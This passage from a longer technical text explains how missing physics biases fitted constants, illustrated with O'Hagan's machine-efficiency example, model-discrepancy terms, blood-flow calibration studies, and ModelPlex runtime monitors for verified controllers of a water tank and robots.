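Suppose the arm has 0.5 N·m of friction in its joint, but an engineer ignores it. The engineer measures a torque of 10.3 N·m as the motor slowly raises the arm through the horizontal, and concludes that the mass is 1.05 kg. Repeating the measurement a thousand times reduces the noise, but the estimate is still 1.05 kg. Lowering the arm gives 0.95 kg, and the disagreement shows that the model is missing something.

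Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, illustrate the problem with a simple machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where the constant β is the machine's efficiency at low effort. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine also has losses that grow with effort, so its output is

y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives the estimates of β from noisy simulated measurements, with their standard deviations in brackets.

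| Number of measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value lies 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and 6.6 standard deviations from it with 91 measurements. More data hardly changes the estimate, but it makes the engineer more confident in a wrong value.

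A wrong model can still predict some quantities well. O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Fitted to 91 measurements, the model gave an initial heating rate of 12.8, when the true value was 10, but it predicted a maximum temperature of 11.9, close to the true 12.2.

The fitting errors often reveal the missing physics. If β is 0.565, the simple machine's output is about 0.05 above the fitted line at an effort of 2 and 0.09 below it at 4. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends extending the model when the errors that remain after fitting follow a smooth or correlated pattern like this. But noise can hide the pattern, and O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see the curve even in this simple example. Fitting the efficiency separately to different ranges of effort also helps, because different results,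 such as 0.605 at low effort and 0.529 at high effort, show that it is not a constant of the machine.

### Adding a term for the model's error

Statisticians handle missing physics by adding an unknown function δ(x), called the model discrepancy:

measurement = βx + δ(x) + noise.

They estimate β and δ together, usually assuming only that δ is smooth and centred on zero. For the simple machine, this gives good predictions within the measured range, and more data improves them. But the estimate of β becomes much more uncertain and still misses the true value. The measurements end at an effort of 4, and more data does not improve the prediction at an effort of 6.

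Any β fits perfectly with a suitable discrepancy δ. At an effort of 2, the real output is 1.18. A β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 gives this value, and so does a β of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.18. More measurements like these cannot resolve the ambiguity, which is the same kind that let networks divide a motion between energy and friction in different ways.

Additional knowledge about the losses can resolve it. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β by requiring that the discrepancy be zero at zero effort, have zero slope there, and slope downwards at two higher efforts. These conditions are plausible for friction, but *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), which reworks the example, points out that such precise conditions are hard to obtain in practice.

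Studies of blood flow found the same bias in a time-dependent model. The simplified model has one constant for the resistance of the blood vessels and one for their elasticity, but it omits a second resistance. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted it to simulated data from a model that includes the second resistance. The error in the fitted resistance grew with the size of the omitted one. The fit also overestimated the measurement noise because it treated part of the missing physics as noise. When the fit included a discrepancy term, the estimated ranges covered the true constants.

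*Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) fitted the simplified model to several simulated individuals. A discrepancy term again made the ranges cover the true values, though some were wide. Combining information across individuals narrowed the ranges by about a third for resistance and almost half for elasticity. This worked well because the missing physics was very similar in all the individuals.

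### Proofs over a range of constants

An engineer who cannot determine a constant precisely can try to prove that the machine is safe for every value the constant might have. Suppose the block on a spring must not hit a wall 20 cm away. The stiffness is 100 N/m, the mass is between 0.9 and 1.1 kg, and the friction coefficient c is between 0.15 and 0.25 kg/s. A controller may apply any force up to F = 0.1 N.

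The worst controller always pushes with full force in the direction of motion. If the block starts at rest, its swing then levels off at approximately

4F/(πcω),

where ω is the block's natural frequency. The largest value within the range occurs for the heaviest block with the least friction and is 8.9 cm, compared with 6.4 cm for a block of 1 kg with c = 0.2 kg/s. The block therefore cannot reach the wall, whichever values in the range are correct and whatever plan an optimizer chooses. If the range included zero friction, there would be no such limit.

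In this example, the worst case lies at one end of each range. In a more complicated system it may lie inside the range, so testing only the extreme values is not a proof. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a theorem prover that treats constants as symbols, so it can cover infinitely many values at once.

Their example is a water tank. A controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, where a negative f drains the tank. At most 1 litre per second can flow in or out, and the controller must also satisfy

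f ≤ (x_max − x)/ε,

where x_max is the highest permitted level. Before the next measurement, the level can rise by at most fε, which is no more than the remaining space. The tank therefore never overflows, and the proof holds for every permitted level and every positive ε.

Such a proof assumes that the real constants lie within the range and that the equations have the right form. If the block has dry friction of 0.0785 N, as in an earlier example, no value of c describes it correctly. The worst controller would then widen the swing by about 1.4 mm every second, and the block would hit the wall after about two and a half minutes. To cover this case, the engineer has to add dry friction to the proof as another possible loss. The passivity guarantee for robot arms covers a much larger class of models, but it only bounds the energy.

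### Checking the model during operation

Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex to check during operation whether a proof still applies to the real machine. It derives three monitors from the verified model:

- The controller monitor checks whether the verified model permits the action that the controller has chosen.
- The model monitor checks whether the model can explain the change from the last measured state to the current one.
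- The prediction monitor checks whether the chosen action is safe until the next measurement, even if the real system deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

If a check fails, a fallback action replaces the controller's choice. For the water tank, this could be to stop the inflow.

Suppose a tank with a limit of 100 litres contains 95, and the controller acts every 10 seconds. The verified rule allows an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If the controller requests that maximum and the valve delivers 0.1 litres per second more, the level rises to 101 litres. The model monitor detects the deviation only after the tank has exceeded its limit. A prediction monitor that allows for a deviation of 0.1 litres per second would have rejected any request above 0.4, and the level would have stayed within the limit.

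The prediction monitor works only if there is a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. If the valve sticks and delivers 1 litre per second, the tank overflows despite the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible without such a limit, although the model monitor can still detect deviations at each measurement. The method also requires measurements to arrive on time and the fallback to work. A command to stop the inflow will not help if the valve no longer closes.

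The model monitor needs some tolerance because no real tank follows the idealised equation exactly. Each check starts from the latest measured state, so slow errors can stay within this tolerance indefinitely. For example, Foucault's pendulum moves about 3 mm away from the non-rotating model's prediction during one swing. A monitor that compared positions once per swing with a tolerance of 1 cm would never raise an alarm, however far the plane of the swing had turned from the original forecast. The safety proof still holds if the prediction monitor allows for deviations of this size, because the proof depends only on what can happen before the next measurement.

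The controller can be unverified software, because the monitors check each of its choices. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend this approach to the running program in *VeriPhy*. The safety of the machine then depends on whether its physical surroundings behave as modelled, which verified monitors check during operation. Bohrer and colleagues evaluated the resulting controller and monitors on commercially available robot hardware.

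The same monitors can restrict an optimizer that plans with a wrong model, but they enforce only the property that the engineer has proved. If the engineer has proved only that the block stays away from the wall, the controller monitor will accept the weak motor from the previous section, which is a safe choice but can never complete the task.
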